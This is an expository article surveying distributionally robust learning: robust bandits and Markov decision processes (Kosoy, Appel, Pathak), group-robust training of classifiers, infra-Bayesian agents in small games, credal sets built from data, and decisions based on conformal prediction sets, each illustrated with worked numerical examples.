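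The difficulty doesn't keep growing with the radius. When the radius reaches log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, the adversary can make any possible next state certain, so the learner only has to discover which next states are possible, not their exact probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that this takes about SA/0.01 samples, however small ε is. When the radius is small enough, their upper bound falls to the ordinary requirement.

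Discounting has a large effect on all these figures. For an owner who cares about long-run average reward instead, *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an upper bound proportional to SAt²/ε², where t measures how long the starting state keeps influencing the process. The result requires this influence to fade under every plan, and it limits the size of the set of distributions. A machine that could break beyond repair would not meet the first condition if some plan would keep it from ever breaking.

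## Learning which set of distributions is the right one

The factory owner could draw samples from a simulator at the centre of her set. A traffic engineer may have no such simulator, in which case she can only set the lights each morning, count the cars, and work out from the counts which credal set describes the drivers. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses traffic lights to motivate a theory of this kind of learning. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options called arms, as on a row of slot machines. Kosoy first called her version imprecise bandits and now calls it robust bandits.

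### The engineer's problem

Two roads lead out of a neighbourhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The traffic lights at each junction repeat every minute. If the light on the beach road is red for a fraction b of the minute, drivers meet a red light with probability b and then wait b/2 minutes on average, so the average wait over all drivers on that road is b²/2 minutes. The light on the cinema road is red for a fraction c of the minute, and at each junction the light on the crossing road is red for the rest of the minute.

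Suppose the residents make 800 leisure trips a day on average, and another 400 drivers use the crossing road. The engineer can't predict how the residents will choose between the beach and the cinema. Their choice may depend on the weather, the films showing, or the lights themselves. If she sets b = c = 1/2, the total wait averages 200 minutes a day however the residents divide their trips, and every other setting has a longer average wait in the worst case.

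In general, each hypothesis h gives every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis, h*, is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In each round she picks an arm x, and an adversary who has seen her choice and the whole history picks any distribution in h*(x). She then sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and earns r(x, y). The best worst-case value under the true hypothesis is

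V* = max over x of min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

and her regret after T rounds is TV* minus her expected total reward. Here the reward is the waiting time with its sign reversed, so V* is −200. Each hypothesis resembles a causal law, except that it imposes the same constraints in every round.

The hypothesis of 800 and 400 trips is true even though it doesn't specify the split between beach and cinema. If the engineer's regret grows more slowly than T, her average wait approaches 200 minutes or less. She doesn't need to model why people go to the beach, so errors in such a model can't affect this result.

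As with causal laws, the guarantee holds for every true hypothesis, so a learner with low regret can do better when conditions are mild. Suppose everybody always goes to the beach, and no light may be red for more than 0.9 of the minute. The best setting is b = 1/3 and c = 0.9, which gives a wait of about 135 minutes. If the engineer's list includes the hypothesis that all 800 trips go to the beach, low regret requires her average wait to approach 135 minutes. Otherwise, it can stay at 200 minutes forever without regret.

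### Shrinking a set of hypotheses

Older methods would work if the engineer had only a few settings to choose from. She has a continuum of them, so she can learn only if her hypotheses have some structure. Kosoy assumes that a hypothesis restricts only the mean outcome, through equations that are linear in the outcome and in the hypothesis's unknown parameters. For the engineer, the equations are "beach trips plus cinema trips equal 800" and "crossing trips equal 400", with the two numbers unknown. The reward must also be convex in the outcome and must not change too steeply with it.

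In this setting, the learner has to see more than her reward, because an equation on a single number either fixes it or leaves it free. The restrictions must also be equations. Kosoy reports that simple examples in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

Her algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the most optimistic one, whose best arm has the highest worst-case value, and plays that arm repeatedly. Suppose the engineer knows there are 400 crossing trips but thinks there could be 400 to 800 leisure trips. The optimistic figure is 400, so she sets b = c = 2/3 and expects a wait of 133 minutes. If there are 800 leisure trips, the wait is 222 minutes, but her counts soon show that 400 is wrong.

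Optimism works because a mistaken hypothesis can leave the average reward below V* only if it also fails to fit the outcomes. If the average outcome satisfies the optimistic hypothesis's equations, the average reward is at least that hypothesis's worst-case value, which is at least V*. Otherwise, the learner has evidence against the hypothesis.

The algorithm stays with an arm until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set of hypotheses, in the direction tested, by a factor of at least 2(D + 1), where D is the dimension of the parameter space. It then removes the hypotheses that fit badly and starts a new cycle. Averages over τ rounds have errors of about 1/√τ, so a cycle of τ rounds adds regret proportional to √τ. After about D² cycles, up to a logarithmic factor, the set is too thin for the remaining errors to matter. With N cycles over T rounds in total, these regrets sum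 to at most a multiple of √(NT), so total regret grows like √T.

The full bound, up to logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with T, is

(R/s) D² W^(5/6) √T,

where W is the number of independent equations and R and s describe the geometry of the problem. The number of arms doesn't appear, because the algorithm only ever plays arms that are best under some hypothesis.

The parameter s is the sine of an angle. Suppose the possible mean outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis restricts them to a straight line through it. The angle is then the one between the line and the disc's edge where they cross. If the line passes through the centre, this is a right angle and s = 1. If the line passes 0.99 from the centre, the angle is small and s is about 0.14. A point on that line only 0.01 outside the disc is 0.059 from the nearest point that is both on the line and in the disc. A small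 error in estimating the outcome can therefore become a much larger error in the worst-case reward, which is why the bound contains 1/s.

R works like a condition number. It compares the equations' highest and lowest sensitivity to a change in the outcome across hypotheses and arms. Kosoy proves lower bounds showing that regret must grow with parameters of this kind in special cases, so a better algorithm could not remove all of them from the regret bound.

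These parameters are harmless in some natural problems. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. The probability of one symptom depends on the doses and on an unknown trait of the patient. A second symptom is unpredictable. The probability of a third depends on the doses, on further unknown traits, and on which of the other two occurred. For chains of conditional probabilities like this one, s = 1 and R is at most four times the number of stages, so at most 12 here.

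Regret can also grow in proportion to log T, much more slowly than √T, if there is a gap. This means that whenever an optimistic hypothesis leads the learner to an arm that isn't the best, the mean outcomes it predicts for that arm are at least some fixed distance from the true ones. The learner then notices each mistake after a limited number of rounds.

### When is a class of sets learnable?

Kosoy's bounds cover linear equations. Appel and Kosoy explain what makes any class of hypotheses learnable in terms of a number called the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers had developed for hypotheses that assign each action a single distribution.

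The learner keeps an estimate M̄, which gives a predicted outcome distribution for each action a. Its disagreement with a hypothesis M at a is the one-sided distance D(M̄(a) → M(a)), defined as it was for sets of histories but using the Hellinger distance. The squared Hellinger distance between distributions μ and ν is half the sum of (√μ(o) − √ν(o))² over the outcomes o. If M allows any success probability from 0.4 to 0.9, an estimate of 0.5 is at distance 0, and an estimate of 0.3 is at distance 0.07.

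Let V_M be the best worst-case value under M, and let f(a) be the expected reward of action a under the estimate. For a price γ on squared distance, define

dec(γ, M̄) = min over p of max over M of { V_M − E[f(a)] − γ E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] },

where p is a lottery over actions and the averages are over actions drawn from p. The first two terms give the shortfall against what M guarantees. The last term gives credit for actions whose outcomes would expose a disagreement between M and the estimate. A good lottery therefore either earns enough or teaches enough, whichever hypothesis is true. The coefficient at accuracy ε is

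dec(ε) = max over M̄ of min over γ > 0 of { max(dec(γ, M̄), 0) + γε² }.

For example, suppose the bird doesn't know which of two levers is sure to deliver seeds at least 70% of the time, and its estimate is 0.7 − δ for both. Its shortfall is δ whichever lever it uses. It should choose at random, because using only lever 1 would give it no evidence about the hypothesis that concerns lever 2. The average squared distance from either hypothesis is then about δ²/3.4. A tiny δ means a small shortfall, and a large δ soon shows up in the data. Among estimates that treat the levers alike, the worst has a δ of about 1.8ε, so the coefficient for these estimates is about 1.8ε.

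To turn the coefficient into a regret bound, the learner needs good estimates. Appel and Kosoy produce them with an artificial prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimates are far from it. The algorithm sets the estimates so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. This prevents any bettor from profiting for long, so the estimates must stay close to every true hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99.9% probability that the squared distances between the estimates and a true hypothesis add up to at most 14.5, however long the run lasts.

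However, a prediction can be close to a true hypothesis's set and still be too high. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from an arm that actually yields 0.8, while the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction lies inside the set, so its distance is zero, but it is off by 0.1. The market therefore has an extra, pessimistic bettor that makes money whenever the estimates overstate the reward.

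If the squared distances add up to β, the regret is at most 2T dec(√(β/T)) plus small terms for exaggerated rewards and for the chance that the estimates fail. The lower bound is weaker, as three cases show. The powers of T omit logarithms and the effect of estimation.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret is at most about | Regret is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | No bound from this result |
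| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The two bounds still determine which classes are learnable at a power-law rate, meaning that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. A class is learnable at such a rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and good enough estimates exist. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm achieves a power-law rate.

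For linear equations with finitely many outcomes, the new bound replaces D² with D, which matches the classical theory of linear bandits.

The second application concerns robust Markov decision processes like the factory's machine, but with unknown sets of distributions and no simulator. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of about H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3), again up to logarithms. One factor of H in the earlier bound comes from a different assumption about the size of the rewards. If we ignore that factor and constants, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds about S⁷A. This threshold is 256 episodes for a problem with two states and two actions, and 50 million for one with ten states and five actions.

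The proof replaces each hypothesis in the original class with a weaker one. For each state and step, the replacement requires only that, after one specified action, the reward plus a certain function of the next state averages at least some number. This requirement is one line of the robust Bellman equation, written as an inequality. The replacement is true whenever the original is, and low regret under the replacement implies low regret under the original, so the learner can ignore the rest of the transition probabilities. However, nobody knows how to run the resulting algorithm in a reasonable time.

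### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a narrower setting in which a fast algorithm exists. The arms x and the outcomes y each fill a ball, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis requires the mean outcome to satisfy

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where the matrices B and C and the vector d are unknown. The solutions must also stay clear of grazing the edge of the outcome ball, with a sine of at least s.

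The vector w = (1, x, y) combines an arm x with a mean outcome y. The equation confines w to a fixed subspace L, so learning the hypothesis means learning L. IUCB starts with every hypothesis and removes some, whereas the new algorithm starts with a guess that contains almost no outcomes and adds more. This guess is an ellipsoid, the set of all w with wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1, and it begins as a small ball around the origin.

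The learner plays one arm throughout each block of n rounds. If some arm has no outcome in the ellipsoid, she plays that arm to learn about it. Otherwise, she plays the arm with the best worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid. At the end of the block, she averages the outcomes to get ȳ. If w̄ = (1, x, ȳ) lies outside the ellipsoid, she replaces V with V + w̄w̄ᵀ, which stretches the ellipsoid to include w̄.

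She may never learn all of L. If the residents always went to the beach, an engineer using this method would never find out that they might go to the cinema, and would plan as if they couldn't. On the day they did, her ellipsoid would grow. Such surprises are expensive but rare, and the regret bound follows from counting them:

- A block that stretches the ellipsoid can cost up to about n. Each stretch more than doubles the determinant of V, which cannot grow very large, so the number of these blocks is at most proportional to log n.
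- In any other block, the average outcome was already in the ellipsoid, so the reward is at least the value that made the learner choose the arm. Averaging over n rounds leaves an error of about 1/√n, so the ellipsoid never strays further than that from L. The chosen arm's value is therefore at least V* minus about 1/√n. The block costs about √n, and the T/n blocks together cost T/√n.

The total is about n log n + T/√n, which is smallest, up to logarithms, when n = T^(2/3). With a million rounds, each block has 10,000 rounds, and each term is about 10,000 if we ignore constants and logarithms.

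This wastes time, because the learner finishes every block even when the first few outcomes are far outside the ellipsoid. To improve on it, Kosoy and Pathak replace the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty. Let p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w, and score each arm by

U(x) = min over y of { r(x, y) + λp(x, y) }.

With high probability, no outcome's reward falls short of the arm's true worst-case value by more than c√p, for a constant c that depends on the problem and, logarithmically, on T. Since c√p is never more than λp + c²/(4λ), every arm's score is at least its true worst-case value minus c²/(4λ). The arm with the highest score therefore satisfies, for every outcome y,

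V* − r(x, y) ≤ λp(x, y) + c²/(4λ).

Applied to the average outcome ȳ of a block of n rounds, this bounds the block's regret by λnp(x, ȳ) + nc²/(4λ). The learner can compute np(x, ȳ) after every round and ends the block as soon as it reaches 1. The first term is then about λ for each block, however long the block lasts, and there are at most about log T blocks. The second terms add up to about T/λ over all blocks, so the total regret is roughly λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T gives a regret of about √T. For a million rounds this is about 1,000 instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

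The remaining difficulty is finding the arm with the highest score, which is a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, as it did for the device and the seller, which leaves a single quadratic problem with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. The problem isn't concave, but an algorithm that Daniel Bienstock published in 2016 solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints in polynomial time. The hidden factor in the regret is polynomial in the dimensions, 1/s and the size of the rewards.

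No learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. An ordinary linear bandit is the special case where the outcome is just the reward and the equation sets its mean to θ·x for an unknown θ. Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved in 2008 that regret in linear bandits must grow at least as fast as √T.

Kosoy and Pathak say that the language model GPT-6 Astra improved their bound from T^(2/3) to √T, and that models drafted the detailed proofs in the appendix under their direction. The argument above is short enough to check by hand, but the work is very new and the longer proofs deserve independent checking.

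### Small changes that make it intractable

Slightly different versions of the problem have no polynomial-time learner with regret below some fixed power of T, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex | Hard |
| Arms form a simplex | Easy, because only the corners matter |
| Arms form a cube | Hard |
| The matrix C may depend on the arm | Hard |

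The hard cases in the table are hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis, because finding the best arm under that hypothesis is intractable. If we had a fast learner, we could use it to find a good arm by running it on a simulated adversary that always returns the worst outcome, then picking at random one of the arms it played. If the learner has low regret, that arm is probably close to the best.

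Finding the best arm can be computationally hard when the arms form a cube. Suppose a network consists of points joined by lines, and each arm assigns every point i a number xᵢ between −1 and 1. Kosoy and Pathak build a hypothesis under which the arm's worst-case value rises with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all the lines. The sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1, and there it equals four times the number of lines that join a −1 to a 1. In a triangle, the corner (1, 1, −1) gives 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, because two of the three lines join a −1 to a 1. The best arm therefore splits the points into two groups with as many lines as possible between them. Finding such a split is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

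The simplex is the most troubling case, because any distribution over finitely many outcomes is a point in a simplex. But these results describe how the work grows with the number of dimensions. The engineer has only two fractions to set and can search a fine grid.

Learning can be computationally hard even when planning is easy. Suppose the hypothesis is a hidden group of k people in a network, and every pair in the group is certain to score. Each arm is a guess at the group, and its reward is the fraction of pairs in the guess that score. Planning is easy because an agent that knows the group can guess it. But in every round, the adversary can make all pairs of friends score and no others. These outcomes are consistent with every group of k mutual friends, so a learner with low regret would have to find one. Finding such a group is the clique problem, which is also NP-hard.

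### A harder benchmark

The usual approach to unrealizable problems is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best strategy in some class. In adversarial bandits, this benchmark is the best fixed arm in hindsight. Over a long run, the true hypothesis's best arm averages at least V*. The best arm in hindsight does at least as well, so low regret against it implies low regret in the robust problem. With few arms, the agnostic guarantee is better, and the standard algorithm, Exp3, achieves it with a regret of about √(AT) for A arms.

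Treating each arm separately works badly when there are many arms. A 20-dimensional cube has over a million corners, so if each corner is an arm, the bound is useless for the first million rounds. Methods for infinitely many arms assume that the reward depends on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly. The engineer can't assume this, because drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light becomes slightly longer.

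In problems with states, a learner may take impractically long to match the best choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that, for a family of robust Markov decision processes, regret against this benchmark is exponential in the length of an episode. For example, suppose nature picks a secret sequence of 30 left or right moves, like the code to a combination lock, and the learner gets a reward of 1 only for making all of them. The best plan in hindsight earns 1 in every episode, but the learner may need about a billion episodes to find it.

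The worst-case benchmark avoids the problem, but it seems to do so by lowering the standard. If the only true hypothesis allows any reward from 0 to 1, its best worst-case value is 0, so a learner who never opens the lock has no regret.

With the robust benchmark, the designer chooses which regularities the learner must find, and the guarantee is only as strong as that choice. Adding a hypothesis for each of the billion combinations would raise the standard, but it would also make the problem as hard as before. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting the choice is broad, because the class contains every system with a given number of affine equations and a large enough sine. If the outcomes obey one of these systems, the learner has to exploit it, even if nobody foresaw it.

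The hindsight benchmark can also mislead when the environment reacts to decisions. If the residents always went to the beach while the lights were even, the benchmark assigns the setting b = 1/3 and c = 0.9 a wait of 135 minutes, assuming the trips would have stayed the same. Under the engineer's original hypothesis, that setting could also have led to a wait of 415 minutes, for instance if a popular film had opened. The worst-case benchmark suits her if she cares about such days. If she is confident that drivers ignore the lights, the worst-case benchmark is too cautious, and she should add hypotheses that express that confidence.

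### Learners who face each other

Other learners are an especially hard part of the environment to model. Suppose Alice and Bob play a known game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. So if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's learning strategy may have to lie outside it, which makes Alice's assumption about Bob false. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a broad, natural class that contains its own learners, so that both assumptions can be true. It remains open despite partial progress. A partial hypothesis helps because it can be true of Bob without describing his whole strategy. Kosoy and Pathak connect the grain-of-truth problem to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue their users' goals. They see alignment as a learning problem in which many AI systems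 and people have only partial information about one another's behaviour and goals. No agent can count on being more complex than everything around it, so they expect alignment to need efficient learners for unrealizable problems. They call their result a small step. It covers only repeated choices in which only the learner's knowledge carries over between rounds.

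## Tests on trained classifiers and simulated agents

An image classifier that is right 97% of the time can still be wrong about 40% of the images of one kind. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In most of the 4,795 training pictures, waterbirds appear against water and landbirds against land, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. A network can do well on average by relying on the background, but it then fails on birds in unusual places.

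### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues divided the pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and trained a network to minimise its worst-case loss over all mixtures of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst case is simply the highest group loss. This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group-robust training for short.

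Training alternates between updating an adversary, which holds a weight for each group, and updating the network. Each step draws a group at random and an example from it, computes the loss ℓ on that example, multiplies the group's weight by exp(ηℓ) for a step size η, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight. With four equally weighted groups and η = 0.1, a loss of 2 raises the group's weight from 0.25 to 0.289. If the loss is convex in the network's parameters, the gap between the worst-case loss and its lowest possible value shrinks like 1/√T over T steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so evidence that the method works for them has to come from experiments.

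With standard settings, the method did little on two of the three datasets. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the rarest group was blond men, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. On pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other, it rose only from 65.7% to 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues explain that a large network can fit almost every training example, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and the adversary has nothing to work with. The errors appear only on new examples. (On the birds, worst-group accuracy did rise from 60.0% to 76.9%, which fits poorly with their statement that they found no improvement.)

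The remedy was stronger regularisation, either through a much larger penalty on the network's parameters or by stopping training early. The network could no longer fit every training example, so the objective determined which ones it got wrong. With the larger penalty, ordinary training did poorly on the rare birds, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. Group-robust training reached 84.6%. Because small groups generalise worse, a further version added C/√n to the loss of each group with n examples. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

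The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, after a wider search for the best settings. Upweighting means drawing examples from each group equally often during training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| Celebrities | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

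Upweighting produces most of the gain on the two image tasks and none on the sentence task. In theory, a fixed weighting can do as well as group-robust training when the loss is convex, because the minimax theorem guarantees a least favourable distribution under which the robust model is a best fit. For non-convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues construct a counterexample with two data points, in which the robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every fixed weighting gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

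Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the leading methods with balancing the classes or groups, either by reweighting or by discarding data. Balancing matched the best worst-group accuracy, trained faster and added no settings to tune. Balancing the bird pictures by discarding data leaves only 224 of the 4,795. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can still lower the worst group's error for a linear classifier that maximises its margin, if the data have heavy tails. A few extreme examples determine such a classifier's boundary, and larger groups contain more of them.

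Idrissi and colleagues also found that knowing the groups matters much more for choosing among finished models than for training them. Choosing the model with the best worst-group accuracy applies the worst-case rule to a short list of candidates, so their results count against the special training procedure more than against the rule. They also suggest that these benchmarks, with their badly unbalanced groups, are a poor test of whether the procedure adds anything to balancing.

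### Why a ball around the data changes little

Group-robust training requires somebody to name the groups. A relative-entropy ball around the training data would avoid this, but Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that such a ball doesn't help when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The result holds for every f-divergence.

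Suppose a classifier is wrong with probability R on the training distribution. The adversary wants to put as much probability as he can on the examples it misclassifies. These all have the same loss, so favouring some over others would use up the radius without increasing the expected loss. He therefore multiplies the probability of every misclassified example by one factor and that of every correctly classified example by another. This is the same problem as that of the device, with R in place of the failure probability, so at a relative-entropy radius of 0.05 an error rate of 10% becomes 20.7%. Worst-case error rises with R until it reaches 100%, so minimising worst-case error selects the same classifier as minimising R.

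Training programs minimize a smooth loss instead of the count of errors, so robust training can give a different classifier from ordinary training, but the difference is not helpful. Hu and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no classifier, any solution that robust training converges to is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

The proof assumes that the adversary can reweight each example separately, so it doesn't apply to a set of distributions that ties the examples' weights together. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and we compare two classifiers under the chi-squared divergence with a radius of 0.05.

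| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the large group | 4% | 9% |
| Error in the small group | 40% | 9% |
| Ordinary error | 7.6% | 9% |
| Worst case, reweighting single examples | 13.5% | 15.4% |
| Worst case, reweighting whole groups | 10.0% | 9% |

Of the three overall error rates, only the one in the last row favours B. The worst case in that row is the ordinary error plus √0.05 times the standard deviation of error across groups, so it penalises uneven performance. The result also doesn't apply to a transport ball, because a transport ball moves examples instead of reweighting them, so its worst case depends on how close they lie to the classifier's boundary.

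Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers in 12 comparisons on eight datasets, using a relative-entropy radius of 0.5, which is large enough to turn a 10% error rate into a worst-case rate of 49.5%. They measured the worst error under reweighting of whole groups. Training with the group set lowered this error in 11 comparisons and left it about the same in the other, while training with the unstructured ball raised it in nine. Training with the group set also raised ordinary error in 11 of the 12. On the "adult" dataset, for example, worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The experiment tested only the shifts that the training assumed, so it provides no evidence about shifts that cut across the chosen groups.

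### Infra-Bayesian agents in small games

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests agents that learn from the results of their own actions, whereas a classifier's answers don't affect the examples it sees next. The tests cover only bandits and a few small games in which the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. The program stores a finite list of measures with offsets and counts the pulls and rewards for each arm. It combines hypotheses by a weighted average where it has a prior, and by taking the union of their sets where it has none. When it has only one measure, it makes exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent, which is a useful check on the code.

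In the first bandit, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change in any way within their ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per step than the better arm would give, whereas an agent that always pulls arm 1 can average 0.5 less. Each classical agent in the comparison puts all its prior probability on one of four corner cases, in which each arm's probability is at its minimum or maximum. Arm 1 is better in only one of these cases, where its probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4. According to the paper, a classical agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

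The main game with a predictor is Newcomb's problem. One box visibly contains 1, and a closed box contains 10 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the first box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent correctly takes only the closed box when α is above 0.55. But the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no ambiguity to guard against. The paper notes that evidential decision theory makes the same choice here, and that the same approach plays optimally in a few similar games, some of which require randomising.

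The most informative experiment is a bandit problem with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm gives rewards more often but none over whether the world is risky. Regret is how much less the agent earns than someone who knew the true world would.

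| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit a 1% chance of the loss at each pull and runs of 100 steps. One pull of the trapped arm then lowers the expected reward by 9.6, so the median infra-Bayesian run in the risky setting contains a single mistake. In the safe setting, the agent pulls the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, losing 0.4 each time. The Bayesian with a prior of 1% typically keeps pulling the trapped arm until it loses 1,000, because no earlier outcome reveals the danger.

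The experiment's design favours the cautious agent. If the chance of a risky world is ρ, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10ρ a pull, which is less than the other arm's 0.3 once ρ exceeds 4%. A Bayesian would therefore also avoid the trap unless it was very confident that the world was safe. Even a prior of 50% on each kind of world would be enough. The Bayesian that lost gave a 1% probability to risky worlds, which occurred 99% of the time. It had still included the true world among the possibilities, so the experiment tests a bad prior rather than misspecification as defined here. The experiment does show the trade-off fairly. Without a prior for danger, the cautious agent avoids most of a large loss in risky worlds but gives up more than half of the available reward in safe ones.

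### Building the set from the data

In all these tests, the set came from someone's description of the problem. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) derives it from several training datasets, each from a different source. One of its methods estimates a distribution for each source, allows any distribution to replace a fraction ε of each estimate, and takes all mixtures of the results. If three hospitals find sepsis in 5%, 8% and 10% of patients and ε is 0.1, the set allows rates from 4.5% to 19% at a fourth hospital. With ε = 0, this is the set used in group-robust training. The paper's bounds on a model's error at the fourth hospital depend on that hospital's distribution being in the set.

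Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build a separate set for each case. For a new patient, their method adds up the similar patients in the training data, weighted by closeness, to get a total e. The weighted shares of each diagnosis give an estimate p̂, and the set starts from every distribution p with

D(p̂‖p) ≤ log(1/α)/e,

where α sets how well p must explain the nearby data. This is the reversed relative entropy of the likelihood-ratio test, with a radius that depends on local evidence. At α = 0.95, evidence worth one similar patient gives a radius of 0.051, and evidence worth 100 gives 0.0005. The method then takes the lowest and highest probability of each diagnosis from this ball.

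The decision rule also focuses on large costs by minimising the worst-case expectation of the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold chosen using held-out data. The measure of success is the conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst few per cent of costs.

In a simulated emergency room, each patient is healthy or has flu or sepsis, and the program sends them home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care. Sending a septic patient home incurs a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one incurs a loss of 8. Compared with trusting a single estimate, the new method reduced the average of the worst losses from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the mean loss from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same rule to the single estimate also reduced the worst losses, but it roughly tripled the mean loss because it admitted nearly everyone.

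Only about six of the 120 septic patients in the training data had an unusual presentation, so the network tended to classify such patients as healthy. With 30 of them, the single estimate's worst costs fell to 7.4, close to the new method's 6.49, and a rival credal method did slightly better than both at 6.36. So most of the new method's advantage came from the shortage of unusual cases that the simulation had built into the data.

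Löhr and colleagues also simulated a car with a choice of two routes. The short one crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, and earns 20.4 on average. The detour always earns 14. An agent that maximised its estimated reward crashed on about 27% of drives. An agent that used the tail-focused rule with a single estimate did no better until its data contained a crash, because it had estimated the risk as zero. When the rule was used with the credal set, the crash probability could still be as high as 0.21 after eight safe crossings, and the agent never crashed. It earned about 6 less on average than the short route offers. The result also required 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell, since otherwise small uncertainties about each of the detour's 25 cells would have added up and made the detour look dangerous.

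On medical images with increasing amounts of corruption, the method matched or beat its rivals on the worst losses, and its lead grew with the corruption. But a program that gives every diagnosis the same probability, whatever the image shows, also does well by that measure, though its average loss is poor. The method's average loss is more informative. It was lower than its rivals' under severe corruption and only slightly higher under mild corruption.

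### Acting on a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of answers that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 95%. Conformal prediction produces such lists from any model by checking its past predictions on held-out data. The guarantee requires only that the new case be exchangeable with those data, meaning that their order carries no information. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, treat the list as a credal set: every distribution that gives the listed answers a total probability of at least 1 − α. An action's worst-case expected loss is then

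(worst loss on the list) + α × (worst loss off the list − worst loss on the list),

where the second term counts only if it is positive.

For example, suppose a program reads a chest X-ray and its list contains only "normal". Doing nothing has a loss of 0 if the patient is healthy and 100 if the patient has pneumonia. Further tests have a loss of 6 if the patient is healthy and at most 3 otherwise. The worst-case loss is therefore 100α for doing nothing and 6 for testing, so the rule selects testing when α is above 0.06. An earlier rule by Kiyani and colleagues uses only the answers on the list, so it never selects testing here. If the loss from untreated pneumonia were 10 instead of 100, both rules would select doing nothing at any α below 0.6.

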